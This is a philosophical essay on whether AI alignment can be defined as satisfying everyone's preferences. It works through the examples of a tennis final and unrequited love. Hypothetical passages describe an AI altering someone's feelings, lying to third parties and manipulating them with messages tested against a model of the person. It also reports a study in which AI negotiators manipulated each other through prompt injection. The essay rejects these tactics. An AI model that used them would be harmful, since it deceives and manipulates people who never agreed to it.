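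Love is even less suited to a lottery. If Ana and Elena drew lots for Ben, the result would not change how he feels. In Broome's terms, neither woman has a claim on his love, so there is nothing for the lottery to divide fairly. Ben could toss a coin to decide whose dinner invitation to accept, but only because he is free to decide how to spend his evening.

### Could Ana's longing outweigh Ben's reluctance?

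Suppose the AI could make Ben love Ana. She rates her life at 10 now and would rate it at 90 if he loved her. Ben rates his at 60 and would mind the change only slightly, which would lower his rating to 55. By their current preferences, Ana would gain 80 and Ben would lose 5, so under the utilitarian rule, the AI should go ahead.

The worst-off rule gives the same answer, because the lower rating would rise from 10 to 55. The Nash rule protects Ben, because he would refuse a deal that left him worse off than no agreement. A guarantee that nobody ends up worse off than they started would also protect him. The problem therefore comes from letting one person's gain make up for another's loss without the second person's agreement, not from using numbers.

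It is often reasonable to let one person's strong wish outweigh another's mild reluctance. If Ana were in hospital and longed for a visit, most people would say Ben should go even if he was a bit tired. Friendship sometimes requires this, and a utilitarian can fairly ask why love should be different.

She can also question the numbers. Most people would mind more than slightly if a machine rewrote their feelings, and a realistic Ben might rate that future at −500. Ana might gain much less than 80 if part of what she wants is for Ben to love her freely. With realistic numbers, the AI would usually leave him alone. But this protects Ben only if he minds enough. He would have less protection if he were easy-going, and if Ana were desperate enough, her gain could outweigh even a strong objection.

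The number of people affected matters too. If a film star could somehow love a million admirers, and each gained 1 from her love, their combined gain of 1,000,000 would outweigh a loss to her of 900,000.

The utilitarian could reply next that people would feel less secure if they knew the AI might change whom they loved whenever somebody else wanted it badly enough. If a million people each lost 0.01, the total loss would be 10,000, far more than Ana could gain. An AI that secretly altered Ben might avoid this loss, but an AI that doesn't deceive anyone would find it hard to keep such a policy quiet. So a utilitarian has a good reason to want a firm rule against altering people without their consent, instead of a new calculation each time.

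Side effects probably settle the matter in practice, but they seem a poor explanation of why altering Ben would be wrong. They make the wrong depend on how strangers would feel, when Ben has the most obvious complaint. They could also count in favor of the policy, since unrequited love is so common that many hopeful lovers might welcome it.

A utilitarian could instead leave some preferences out of the sum. Excluding malicious ones wouldn't help Ben, because Ana's longing isn't malicious. Excluding wishes about other people's lives might help him, but that rule would protect him before any preferences were added up.

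Finally, she could accept the conclusion. If Ben really would mind only slightly, and Ana's happiness depended on it, perhaps he ought to agree. Some people would admire him for it. But someone who thinks Ben ought to give blood can still object to a nurse who takes it while he is asleep. Likewise, if Ben ought to agree, that is a reason for the AI to ask him, and he could still say no.

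## Should an AI leave contests and love to the people in them?

If Ben says no, the AI could accept his answer. It could also make sure that Carla and Dana have a fair match and let the better player win. On this view, an AI should protect fair procedures and personal choices and leave the results to the people involved. This would not satisfy everyone, since Dana may still lose and Ben may never love Ana, but it might still give people everything they are owed.

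### What are Dana and Ana owed?

People have a claim to something when others owe it to them, and most wishes are not claims. Dana has a claim to an honest umpire, the same rest breaks as Carla, and an opponent who hasn't taken drugs. If the umpire accepts a bribe, he wrongs her even if she wins. But nobody owes her the title before she has won it, so if she loses a fair match, nobody has wronged her, however badly she wanted to win.

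In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls pointed out that some procedures aim at a result we can judge independently. A criminal trial should convict the guilty and nobody else, but it can follow every rule and still reach the wrong verdict. A series of fair bets has no such standard, so the result is fair however the money ends up. The tennis final is more like the bets, because nobody can say in advance that Dana ought to win. Appointing a head teacher is more like the trial, because the pupils need a good head and a scrupulous interview panel can still choose a bad one. So an AI has more reason to question the choice of head teacher than the result of the final.

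A match can also be fair even if the players' opportunities to train were not. Perhaps Carla had private coaches from the age of six while Dana learned on a cracked public court. Dana may have had a claim to better facilities, but giving her free points in the final would be a strange way to make up for the lack of them. The AI could instead build better public courts and make sure that players can pay their rent even if they lose.

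An AI that can predict everything will find it hard to avoid deciding the result. Suppose it runs the tournament and knows that Carla will win if it closes the roof and Dana will win if it doesn't. Either decision picks the winner. The best it can do is follow a rule that the players accepted beforehand, such as closing the roof whenever rain is likely, and ignore what it knows about who will benefit.

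Ana's position is simpler. Ben owes her honesty and the ordinary consideration due to a friend, but not love, so he does nothing wrong if he turns her down kindly.

### Is desire beyond criticism?

Some people believe that others owe them love or sex. In 2014, Elliot Rodger murdered six people in California after complaining that women had rejected him, and some self-described "incels" (involuntary celibates) later treated him as a martyr. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan discusses his case in *Does anyone have the right to sex?* (2018), where she takes it as an axiom that nobody has a right to be desired or an obligation to desire anyone else.

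But Srinivasan thinks the axiom leaves something out. The writer Rebecca Solnit had compared sex to a sandwich, which you can't share unless its owner wants to share it with you. Srinivasan imagines a little girl who comes home from school and says that the other children share their sandwiches with each other but not with her. Her parents suspect this is because she is brown, fat or disabled. No child has to share, but saying so no longer seems enough. A teacher could reasonably introduce a rule about sharing sandwiches, whereas a state that made adults share sex would be grossly authoritarian. Solnit replied that when you yourself are the sandwich, you decide who gets a bite. Srinivasan agreed, but maintained that oppression helps shape who is desired.

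Suppose Ana uses a wheelchair, and Ben has never considered dating a disabled woman. He still doesn't owe her his love. But an AI that runs a dating service influences desire. If it learns that users tend to skip disabled people and therefore shows their profiles less often, fewer people will meet Ana. Srinivasan similarly thinks that apps deepen existing prejudices when they reduce people to their face, height, weight, age, race and a witty line.

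The AI could stop ranking people in this way without changing anyone's feelings. Srinivasan also mentions more inclusive sex education and more diverse advertising, though she thinks it naive to expect such measures to fully free desire from discrimination. She asks whether people have a duty to change their own desires as best they can. For example, the writer Lindy West studied photographs of fat women and tried to see them as beautiful. Ben could try something similar. If it worked, he might start to find disabled women attractive but still not fall in love with Ana.

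### Who decides what is fair?

An AI that protects fair procedures needs to know which procedures are fair. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, argue that AI should be aligned with principles that come from a fair process. They reject two more familiar targets, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", because neither gives an AI enough guidance when it deals with several parties. Being helpful to Ana and harmless to Ben, for instance, doesn't settle whether the AI may tell her what he said about her. They also think these targets ignore the need to justify an AI's actions to the people they affect.

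Their approach suits the tennis final well. Suppose all 128 players agree on the rules before the draw, when nobody knows who will reach the final. They might allow AI coaching for everyone or for no one, but they would be very unlikely to agree to let the AI pick a favourite. When Dana loses, the AI can point to rules she helped make.

Whole societies find it harder to agree. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) compares the task to democracy and points out that we have to ask who should choose the rules as well as what they should be. It expresses hope that people will develop fairer and more participatory processes. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov are more critical of current methods in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025). They consider crowdsourcing, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written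 principles. They argue that where reasonable people disagree about morality, none of these methods gives us enough reason to think the AI's answers are right or politically legitimate.

This is an objection to how developers choose principles today, and Gabriel and Keeling could accept much of it. It also matters for love. Many people think Ben alone should decide whom he marries, but in some families parents expect a say. An AI that protects Ben's choice takes a side. It has a good reason to, because Ben has to live with the marriage, but his parents may not see the AI as neutral.

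Even principles that everyone accepts leave many questions unsettled. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) cites evidence that the stated principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial share of the preference data used to train models. Everyone might agree that Ana should respect Ben's choice and still disagree about whether she may ask him again next year.

### Can rights and preferences collide?

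An AI may be unable to respect everyone's rights and then satisfy as many preferences as possible. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that rights can conflict with even a very modest rule about preferences, which economists call the Pareto rule. Under this rule, we should not choose an outcome if everyone prefers an available alternative.

Allan Gibbard illustrated the conflict in 1974 with a case loosely based on Gilbert and Sullivan's operetta *Trial by Jury*. Angelina would most like to marry Edwin, but would rather marry the judge than stay single. Edwin would most like both of them to stay single, but would rather marry Angelina than see her marry the judge. The judge wants whatever Angelina wants.

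Edwin has a right not to marry, and Angelina has a right to marry the judge if he is willing. Comparing the outcomes two at a time gives these results:

| Comparison | What settles it | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay single, or Angelina marries Edwin | Edwin's right not to marry | Both stay single |
| Angelina marries the judge, or both stay single | Angelina's right to marry a willing judge | Angelina marries the judge |
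| Angelina marries Edwin, or she marries the judge | Everyone prefers the same one | Angelina marries Edwin |

Staying single beats marrying Edwin, which beats marrying the judge, which beats staying single. Whichever outcome the AI picks, another is better by these standards.

Sen's more general theorem shows that no method of choosing can work for all possible preferences, obey the Pareto rule, and give at least two people the final say over one personal matter each. In Sen's example, which Chang retells, a prude and a lewd man have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would rather make the prude read it than read it himself. If each decides for himself whether to read it, the lewd man reads the book and the prude doesn't, although both would have preferred that the prude read it instead.

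Something similar happens if the AI leaves Edwin and Angelina alone. He declines to marry her and she marries the judge, though both would have preferred to marry each other. Robert Nozick accepted results like this. He thought people's rights fix some features of the world, and society's preferences can guide only the choices that remain. An AI that followed Nozick would therefore sometimes leave people with an outcome that everyone likes less than an available alternative.

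Gibbard's solution was to let people waive their rights. Edwin can see that if he refuses Angelina, she will marry the judge, which he would like even less than marrying her. So he has a reason to waive his right to stay single, and they marry without anyone forcing him. The cycle disappears because his right no longer counts against the marriage.

Barrett, Petron-Brunel and Salles (2004), in *A new approach to rights in social choice theory which incorporates utilitarianism*, reach the same answer with numbers. Angelina gets 10 from marrying Edwin, 5 from marrying the judge and 0 from staying single. Edwin gets 10 if both stay single, 5 if he marries her and 0 if she marries the judge. Benefits that someone gets by violating another person's right count for nothing, and all others count in full. If Edwin marries Angelina freely, the total is 10 + 5 = 15, the highest possible. If the only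 alternative is staying single and she forces him to marry her, her 10 counts for nothing, so the total is 5, compared with 10 if both stay single.

This method would also protect Ben in the earlier calculation, where Ana gained 80 and he lost 5. Her gain would come from violating his right, so the AI would ignore it. But somebody has to decide what rights people have before the calculation starts.

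Sen objected that Gibbard's system always sacrifices the right and never the Pareto rule. Chang replies that each person decides which of his wishes matters more. If Edwin cares more about keeping Angelina from the judge than about staying single, it seems paternalistic to stop him from acting on that, though it is not an attractive reason to marry someone. Barrett and colleagues note that society might refuse to count the marriage's benefits because Edwin's motive is unethical, in which case the best outcome is for Angelina to marry the judge.

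Agreements to waive rights can also be hard to enforce. The lewd man can hand over the book, but he can't easily make sure the prude reads it. A commenter on John Holbo's blog post *Lewd and Prude* (2009) adds that if the state enforced the deal, it would have to punish the lewd man for picking up another copy a week later. Few liberals would want that. Enforcing a promise to marry would be worse, and no court could enforce a promise to love.

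The economist Kotaro Suzumura describes a more technical problem in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures* (2007). In Gibbard's system, people waive a right if using it could set off a chain of responses that leaves them no better off. This requires them to know a great deal about each other. Another economist, Jerry Kelly, suggested that people should waive a right only if using it could leave them worse off. Suzumura proved that with this change, no method can respect the remaining rights for every possible set of preferences.

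The AI imagined here has all the information Gibbard's system needs. It could predict that Edwin would waive his right, but he has not waived it until he says so. If Angelina agrees, the AI could tell him that the judge is about to propose and let him decide. It could also ask Angelina whether she wants a husband who married her only to keep her from someone else.

### Should the AI coach both finalists?

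An AI can leave the result to the players and still help them. It could coach Carla and Dana equally well, which seems fair. But equal coaching may have the same drawback as an extra year of education for every job applicant, which costs them all more and leaves their ranking unchanged.

Suppose winning is worth 100 hours of training to each player, and each player's chance of winning equals her share of the hours they train. If Carla trains for *x* hours and Dana for *y*, Carla's expected gain is

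100*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*.

She keeps adding hours until the effort of another hour would equal its expected benefit, which happens when 100*y*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1. Dana reasons the same way, so both train for 25 hours. Each has an even chance of winning, worth 50, and a net gain of 25 after subtracting 25 for her training.

Suppose the AI makes every hour of training twice as effective for both of them. Their shares stay the same, so they still train for 25 hours each and have an even chance. But good coaching may also reduce the role of luck. Suppose the odds now depend on the squares of the hours, so that a player who trains for 30 hours against 20 wins 69% of the time instead of 60%. Because extra training now improves a player's odds by more, both end up training for 50 hours. They still have an even chance of winning, but the training uses up everything they could expect to gain.

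This calculation counts only the downsides of training. Real players may enjoy it, and coaching could prevent injuries and give the crowd a better match. Equal coaching also changes the result if the players were unequal before. If Carla already had an excellent coach and Dana had none, giving both the same AI would help Dana more. Carla would lose an advantage, but she was never entitled to be the only player with a good coach.

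Coaching both players also creates a conflict of interest. If Carla mentions that her knee hurts, the AI shouldn't tell Dana, but it could reveal this by advising Dana to play more drop shots. Separate coaches that share no information would avoid the problem. A single AI that understood both players perfectly would have to advise Dana as if it knew nothing about the knee, and Carla would have to trust it to do so.

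### May the AI help Ana win Ben over?

Coaching Ana is different because Ben isn't her opponent or a prize. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that we should ask whether an AI is aligned enough, for whom, and with what downsides. An assistant that did everything Ana wanted might be very well aligned with her and terrible for Ben.

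Some help is plainly fine. The AI can encourage Ana to tell Ben how she feels, let her rehearse the conversation, and point out that she tends to interrupt him. If Ben learned that she had practised, he might be touched. The AI can also suggest that she try sailing because Ben loves it, and if she enjoys it, they will have something in common. But if the AI tells her to claim that she has sailed since childhood, it is helping her deceive him.

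Writing Ana's messages for her is harder to judge. In Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac* (1897), the handsome Christian courts Roxane with letters that Cyrano writes for him. Roxane eventually tells Christian that she would love him for his soul even if he were ugly, and he realises that she loves Cyrano. If an AI supplied all the wit and tenderness in Ana's messages, Ben might fall for someone who didn't exist. But many people ask a friend to look over an important letter, and a shy person may need help to say what she feels. The help seems acceptable as long as the feelings are Ana's own and the facts about her are true.

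The AI's knowledge of Ben also matters. Ana's friends might remember that he likes jazz. An AI that also talks to Ben might know what he fears and when he feels loneliest, which he didn't confide for Ana's use. Even without his secrets, it could test 10,000 possible messages on a model of him and send the one most likely to work. Every word might be true, but the AI would have chosen the words for their effect on him rather than to help him know Ana better. This looks like manipulation by the rough test used earlier, because the message would probably lose much of its power if Ben knew where it came from.

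The AI should also stop helping Ana pursue Ben once he has clearly said no. Like many people in love, she may not see his answer as a refusal and may ask for help writing one more message. The AI can tell her that Ben has already answered. If Elena is also in love with him, coaching both women equally might be fair to them, but Ben would then have two people pursuing him with an AI's help instead of one.

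### What do developers tell their systems to do?

Today's assistants already have to deal with people like Ben, who are affected by a conversation they aren't part of. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, uses the word "principals" for the people whose instructions Claude acts on. When Claude negotiates for a principal, Anthropic wants it to be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. The constitution also says Claude should not deceive or harm third parties on a principal's behalf.

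The constitution rules out influencing people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason. It also says that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. This is close to the rough test applied to Ana's messages. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, said in late 2025 that OpenAI would not allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation or for undermining human autonomy.

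Both companies would therefore presumably want their models to refuse if Ana asked for a plan to exploit Ben's loneliness. Most requests will be less clear-cut. If she asks for a charming reply to his last message, the model has to judge whether it is helping a nervous person express herself or inventing a personality for her. It usually gets only her account, which may leave out that Ben has already said no.

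### What happens when AI agents bargain for opposed parties?

Experiments give a better idea of what AI systems do than written rules, which show what developers intend. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT (2025) held a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, then ran more than 180,000 negotiations between them. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share for themselves. Some entrants manipulated the other AI, rather than the person it represented, through prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into a message to make the AI obey them.

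In 2025, Microsoft researchers tested AI agents that shopped for customers and sold for businesses in a simulated market called Magentic Marketplace. The shopping agents tended to accept the first offer they received, so responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer. A market like this could give every business the same formal chance and still reward speed over quality.

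Anthropic tried something similar with real belongings in *Project Deal* (2026). Claude agents bought and sold on behalf of 69 employees, making 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. People represented by a stronger model got better deals, but those with a weaker model did not seem to notice the disadvantage.

The employees were colleagues trading small items, so they had little reason to be ruthless or suspicious. Still, the result weakens the idea that an AI can protect fairness just by letting everyone bring an agent. If Dana's agent is worse than Carla's at negotiating practice times, Dana may accept a poor schedule and think it fair. She would need an equally good agent, or at least a way to find out that hers was worse.

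These experiments involved prices and terms, on which both sides can compromise. An agent acting for Ben could screen Ana's messages for manipulation and pass on the honest ones. It could also turn her down for him, but as his friend she has a reasonable claim to hear that from Ben.

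## Is preference satisfaction still a workable target for AI?

Dana may lose and Ben may never love Ana, even if every AI involved behaves well. If an aligned AI is one that satisfies everyone's preferences, it has failed both women. The two cases therefore give an argument against defining alignment in this way:

1. An aligned AI satisfies everyone's preferences.
2. Some people have preferences that no AI can jointly satisfy without manipulating or deceiving someone.
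3. An aligned AI does not manipulate or deceive anyone.
4. So, in a world with such people in it, no AI is aligned in this sense.

Carla and Dana can't both win the final, even if the AI is dishonest. Manipulating the loser only seems to help, because the AI would be satisfying a wish it gave her instead of her original one. Ana's and Ben's preferences can both be satisfied, but if Ben doesn't come to love Ana on his own, the AI may have no honest way to make it happen. The final is the safer example because it doesn't depend on any theory of love.

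Someone might reply that an aligned AI is allowed to manipulate people after all. Manipulation could give Ana what she wants, if she would be happy with love produced that way, but one finalist would still lose. We therefore have to give up the claim that alignment means satisfying everyone. Few researchers hold the claim in such a strong form, since preferentism requires only the highest total satisfaction available.

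### What would defeat "as far as possible"?

If an aligned AI only has to satisfy people's preferences as far as possible, Dana's defeat in the tennis final no longer counts against it, because only one player can win. The argument then requires the stronger claim that manipulation or deception would sometimes satisfy people's preferences more fully than any honest action. In those cases, the AI would have to choose the dishonest action because it satisfies preferences more fully, and also avoid it because it is dishonest.

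Ana's case can be an example, since the earlier calculation favoured making Ben love her. The final is an example only if the AI judges itself by the preferences people end up with, because it could then raise its score by talking Dana out of caring.

Defenders of preference satisfaction could say that an AI should satisfy preferences as far as possible *by honest means*. This works, but it makes honesty a separate requirement that limits how the AI may satisfy preferences. They could also make the stronger claim that manipulation never satisfies people's preferences better overall, counting every preference, including the preference not to be manipulated. If so, an AI that aimed only to satisfy preferences would be honest anyway.

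"As far as possible" could also mean as far as everyone agrees. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) describes a method that keeps only the comparisons on which all the rankings agree, then looks for options that no other option beats. Suppose Carla and Dana each rank their own victory first, the other's victory second and a cancelled match last. The method rules out cancellation because both prefer any completed match. It leaves both victories open because they disagree about who should win.

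This rule doesn't protect Ben. Ana prefers the future in which the AI alters him and Ben prefers the one in which it doesn't, so neither future ranks above the other and the AI may choose either. To protect him, the AI would need a further rule, such as not changing anything about a person without their agreement.

### The case for keeping preferences as the target

Preferentists can point out that every theory of value has to deal with conflict, so if conflict were enough to rule out preference satisfaction as a target for AI, it would rule out the alternatives too. If two patients are in equal pain and there is one dose of morphine, an AI that aims only to increase pleasure and reduce pain can't relieve both. Some philosophers think achievement is good for people whether or not they want it, but an AI that promoted achievement would also face conflicts, because only one finalist can win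 a major final.

Aiming to satisfy preferences can produce more conflict than aiming at pleasure, because people can want almost anything, including things about each other. Carla and Dana could both enjoy the evening after the final, whoever won. A preferentist can accept the added conflict as a consequence of taking seriously what people want.

A target can also guide an AI that will never fully reach it. A road safety agency may aim for zero deaths while knowing that some people will die, and judge each measure by how many lives it saves. Similarly, an AI that gives the finalists a fair match, makes sure the loser can pay her rent and introduces Ana to new people satisfies more preferences than one that does nothing.

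But a road agency that cared only about deaths could reach zero by closing the roads. An AI that cared only about leaving no preference unsatisfied might likewise find it easiest to change what people want. Its target also gives less guidance than the agency's when one person's gain is another's loss. Saving one more life is clearly progress, but whether satisfying Carla or Dana brings the AI closer to its target depends on how it weighs their preferences against each other.

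The preferentist's best answer to the worry about changing people is to count their preference not to be changed. Ben wants the AI not to lie to him, and even a lie he never discovers frustrates that preference. A hedonist would find it harder to explain what is wrong with such a lie, because it might cause Ben no pain. Most people probably care a good deal about not being deceived or manipulated, so an AI that counted this properly would usually have a strong reason to be honest.

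### What if Ben doesn't mind being lied to?

Suppose Ana wants Ben to come to a dinner on Saturday, and Ben would rather stay at home. He would come if the AI told him, falsely, that an old friend of his would be there. Having him there is worth 10 to Ana, and losing his evening at home costs Ben 2. Whether the lie raises the total depends on how much he minds being lied to:

| How much Ben minds being lied to | Effect of the lie on the total |
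|---|---|
| A lot (20) | 10 − 2 − 20 = −12 |
| A little (3) | 10 − 2 − 3 = +5 |
| Not at all (0) | 10 − 2 = +8 |
| A lot (20), but three other guests would each gain 5 from his coming | 10 + 15 − 2 − 20 = +3 |

The AI tells the truth only in the first case. If Ben minds only a little, it lies to him because he is easy-going. A trusting person may care little about deception because nobody has ever deceived her badly. The AI would then have less reason to be honest with her than with someone suspicious.

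Some people have no preference about being manipulated. A young child may not know what manipulation is, but most parents would still object to a toy that used her fear of the dark to keep her playing. A preferentist could reply that she would mind if she understood. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that such corrections borrow standards from outside the theory, because somebody has to decide what counts as being fully informed. The reply also doesn't cover an easy-going adult who understands the manipulation and still doesn't mind.

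In the last case, Ben minds a lot, but the other guests' combined preferences outweigh his. If his preference were stronger, it would only take more guests to outweigh it. The loss of trust might count against such lies, but then Ben's protection would again depend on strangers.

The AI could also try to change the preference itself. Over a few months it might persuade Ben that everyone lies and that only naive people object. Kanwal and Tran point out that if alignment means only satisfying the preferences people express, an AI that gets its way by shaping what people want counts as no less aligned than one that respects them. Manipulating Ben would go against what he wants now, but only as much as he now minds being manipulated.

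Ben's preferences still matter to whether the AI may deceive him. If he has told everyone that he would love a surprise party, the AI can help his friends hide one from him, and a ban on deception that ignored his wish would be too strict. His preference works as a permission that only he can give, rather than as one number in a sum, so what Ana and the other guests want can't make a lie acceptable, however much they would gain.

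A preferentist could give everyone's preference against manipulation overriding weight, however weak it is. The AI would then avoid manipulating anyone who minds it even slightly. But the weight would no longer measure how much Ben cares. The AI's designers would have added a rule against manipulation and called it a preference. That may be a good way to build an AI, but it doesn't derive honesty from what people want.

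### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the trouble starts before anybody disagrees. They divide preferentism into four claims:

- People act, roughly, so as to maximise the satisfaction of their preferences.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and engineers should design and assess AI systems by that standard.
- An AI that serves one person should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences.
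- An AI that serves several people should maximise the satisfaction of their aggregate preferences.

The final and Ana's case count mainly against the last of these. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject all four, because they think people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons. Carla may want the title because she values excellence, or because she promised her late coach she would win it. A complete enough ranking of possible futures would record that she doesn't want to win by cheating, but it wouldn't explain why, and the AI needs to know why when something happens that she has never considered.

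A person may not yet have some of the preferences an AI is meant to satisfy. Suppose Dana can't decide between staying in tennis and training as a doctor. If she were exactly indifferent, an extra €100 for staying would settle it, but it doesn't, because she finds the two lives hard to compare. An AI that gave each life a score would assume a preference she hasn't formed, and might steer her towards the higher-scoring life before she had made up her mind.

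It also matters what question people think they are answering. If an AI asks Carla who should win, she could say "me", because she wants to, or "whoever plays better", because that is how tennis works. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking people whether they would enjoy a language model that can write copyrighted stories. Most might say yes, but some of them would say no if asked whether such a model should exist. They suggest that copyright holders might have a veto, which an AI that just counted answers would never give them.

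Even an AI that understands each request has an incentive to steer a user towards easy ones if it tries to maximise its total success across everything she asks for. It might encourage Ana to ask for film recommendations instead of help with Ben. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building systems that try to do each task well but have no preference about which task they get. They admit that nobody yet knows how to do this at scale.

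They mainly propose aligning an AI with standards suited to its social role. By these standards, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what its user wants, doesn't pretend that hard choices are easy, and respects the values behind her requests. It lets those values change without manipulating them. It also respects other people, and may refuse to help her harm them. They think everyone affected by a type of AI should negotiate the standards for it. The AI still has to learn what its user prefers, but it treats her preferences as evidence about how to help her well instead of trying to maximise their satisfaction.

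In the tennis final, this means no single AI has to satisfy both players. An AI coach should help its own player, an AI umpire should call the lines correctly, and an AI that runs the tournament should follow the agreed rules. Each can do its job perfectly even though Dana loses. The advantage over preferentism is clearer in Ana's case, because a good assistant wouldn't lie to Ben to get him to dinner even if he didn't mind being lied to.

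A preferentist may object that people agree to these standards because they prefer the results, so following the standards is just an indirect way to satisfy preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that someone could defend such standards by their consequences. The two views differ when breaking a standard would satisfy more preferences. If an AI aligned with the standard still follows it, the AI isn't deciding each case by people's preferences, even though those preferences helped determine the standard.

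The proposal doesn't settle which tactics an AI coach may use to help its player win. For example, it doesn't say whether the AI may tell Carla to slow the game down because Dana gets nervous when she has to wait. Players might allow that advice from a human coach but forbid it from an AI that could find every nervous habit Dana has. It also isn't obvious who counts as affected. The players do, and probably the spectators, but perhaps also the players who failed to qualify.

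People may also fail to agree on standards for an AI. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that it could follow the standards people *would* agree to. If an AI has little effect on outsiders, each side could use one that follows its own standards. For more dangerous systems, they hope people will at least negotiate minimum safety standards. They also think people will find it easier to agree on norms than on a single scale for ranking every outcome.

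Giving Ana and Ben separate AIs is not enough, because what Ana's assistant does affects Ben. They would need a common rule, for example about whether an assistant may tell its user that somebody is secretly in love with her. Hopeful lovers and people tired of being pursued would want different rules. Most people have probably been both, which gives them a reason to look for a rule they could accept in either position. But even an agreed rule would not satisfy Ana's wish for Ben to love her.

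### Conflicting desires and moral disagreement

Much of the research on whose values an AI should follow is about moral disagreement, which is different from Carla and Dana's problem. Carla doesn't think Dana is wrong to want the title. They agree about the rules, cheating and who deserves to win, but they can't both have what they want.

Moral disagreement can also occur without a conflict of desires. Suppose the ball bounces twice before Carla hits it, and the umpire doesn't notice. One spectator thinks Carla ought to own up, while another thinks that calls are the umpire's job. Neither cares who wins, but each thinks the other is mistaken, and one might convince the other by giving reasons. By contrast, if Carla convinced Dana that Carla had played better, Dana would still wish that she herself had won.

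An AI can easily confuse moral commitments with mere preferences. Edelman and colleagues give the example of one group that ranks free speech above content moderation and another that ranks them the other way round. If the AI has only the rankings, a dispute about truth, democracy and dignity looks like a difference in taste. According to Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, training on human feedback has the same weakness because it treats a deep moral commitment and a passing preference alike.

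Recent impossibility proofs are about morality. In *Mission Impossible*, Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue that no single AI policy can meet the moral requirements of every cultural group. In their model, each group judges every action in a given situation as acceptable or unacceptable. A policy is universally aligned if it takes only actions that every group accepts. They claim that once groups disagree, no policy can be universally aligned if it gives substantive responses instead of just refusing.

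The proof's formal assumption about disagreement is too weak to show that an AI can't satisfy everyone. It requires only that one group accept an action that another rejects. Suppose one group accepts serving either beef or lentils, and another accepts only lentils. They disagree about beef, but an AI that serves lentils satisfies both. The proof needs a situation in which *no* action is acceptable to everyone, which is rarer, though it surely happens.

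In the final, Carla wants to win, but she presumably accepts that Dana may win by playing better, and Dana thinks the same about Carla. An AI that runs a fair match therefore meets both players' moral requirements, even though it disappoints one of them.

Habib and colleagues also consider a case where each group accepts only one action, and no two groups accept the same one. They argue that a policy aiming at fairness or overall welfare would pick among these actions at random, with equal chances, and so would not be aligned with anybody. Like tossing a coin for the headship, this is fairer than always choosing the same group, but it satisfies no more groups on average.

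In a milder version, each group gives its favourite action a value of 1 and every other action a value of *ε*, and counts a policy as aligned if its average value reaches a threshold *τ*. If a lottery gives each of *N* groups an equal chance of getting its favourite, the average value for each group is *ε* + (1 − *ε*)/*N*. Suppose *ε* is 0.1 and *τ* is 0.5. Two groups would each get 0.55 and accept the lottery, but three would each get 0.4 and all reject it. The same calculation applies to rivals who want different winners.

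Habib and colleagues recommend asking people which options they could accept, not just which of two they prefer. This would also help with conflicting desires. Asked to compare, Carla would say she would rather win, but her list of acceptable results would include a fair defeat.

### Would a different target do better?

Some critics think alignment researchers have never worked out what values are. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that the field has borrowed a narrow theory from economics that treats values as individual, measurable and fixed. Of the 94 papers on value alignment they read, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a proxy for values, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation.

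They found these papers by searching for work that cited four influential papers, mostly about training AI on human preferences or feedback. This probably raised the figures, since people who cite such work are likely to use similar methods. Still, it is striking that most papers about aligning AI with values didn't define "values".

Smart and colleagues recommend learning from anthropology. They cite David Graeber's idea that value is how people represent the importance of their own actions to themselves, in some form that their society recognises. This could help an AI understand why a title matters so much to Carla. It might even help a society honour more kinds of success. But even an AI that perfectly understood what winning means to both players could give the title to only one of them.

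Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that human preferences are themselves the problem. People say they want accuracy and honesty, but often reward answers that flatter them. Whole societies can also hold preferences that keep them corrupt or unjust. They therefore want AI to pursue competence, meaning that it solves the user's problem, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above this "floor", they want it to adapt to the many reasonable differences between people and cultures.

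Kazeev and Phan would not let an AI trade honesty for anything else. An AI judged by results might discover that overstating a treatment's benefits makes patients more likely to take it, and so learn to lie to patients for their own good. Treating honesty as a fixed limit rules out that lie, however much good it would do. The same rule would stop the AI from lying to Ben, even if he didn't mind and every other guest would benefit. In practice, they accept some compromise, such as letting the AI write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a testimonial.

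This handles deception better than adding up preferences does, but handles conflict less well. For Kazeev and Phan, the user's goal determines what counts as competence. If Carla and Dana are both users, the AI is fully competent for one only if it fails the other. The floor also gives Ben only limited protection. The law would presumably stop an AI from drugging him, and honesty would stop it from lying to him, but Ana's assistant might still choose true statements that persuade him because he is lonely.

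Kazeev and Phan also object to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' reliance on agreement, because a fair procedure among people with bad values may just endorse those values. In a community where nearly everyone thinks that parents should choose their daughters' husbands, for example, a negotiated standard might require an assistant to help the parents. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that nobody could reasonably reject an acceptable standard, and that the daughter could reasonably reject this one. But that reply depends on a judgement about what is reasonable, which the community might not share.

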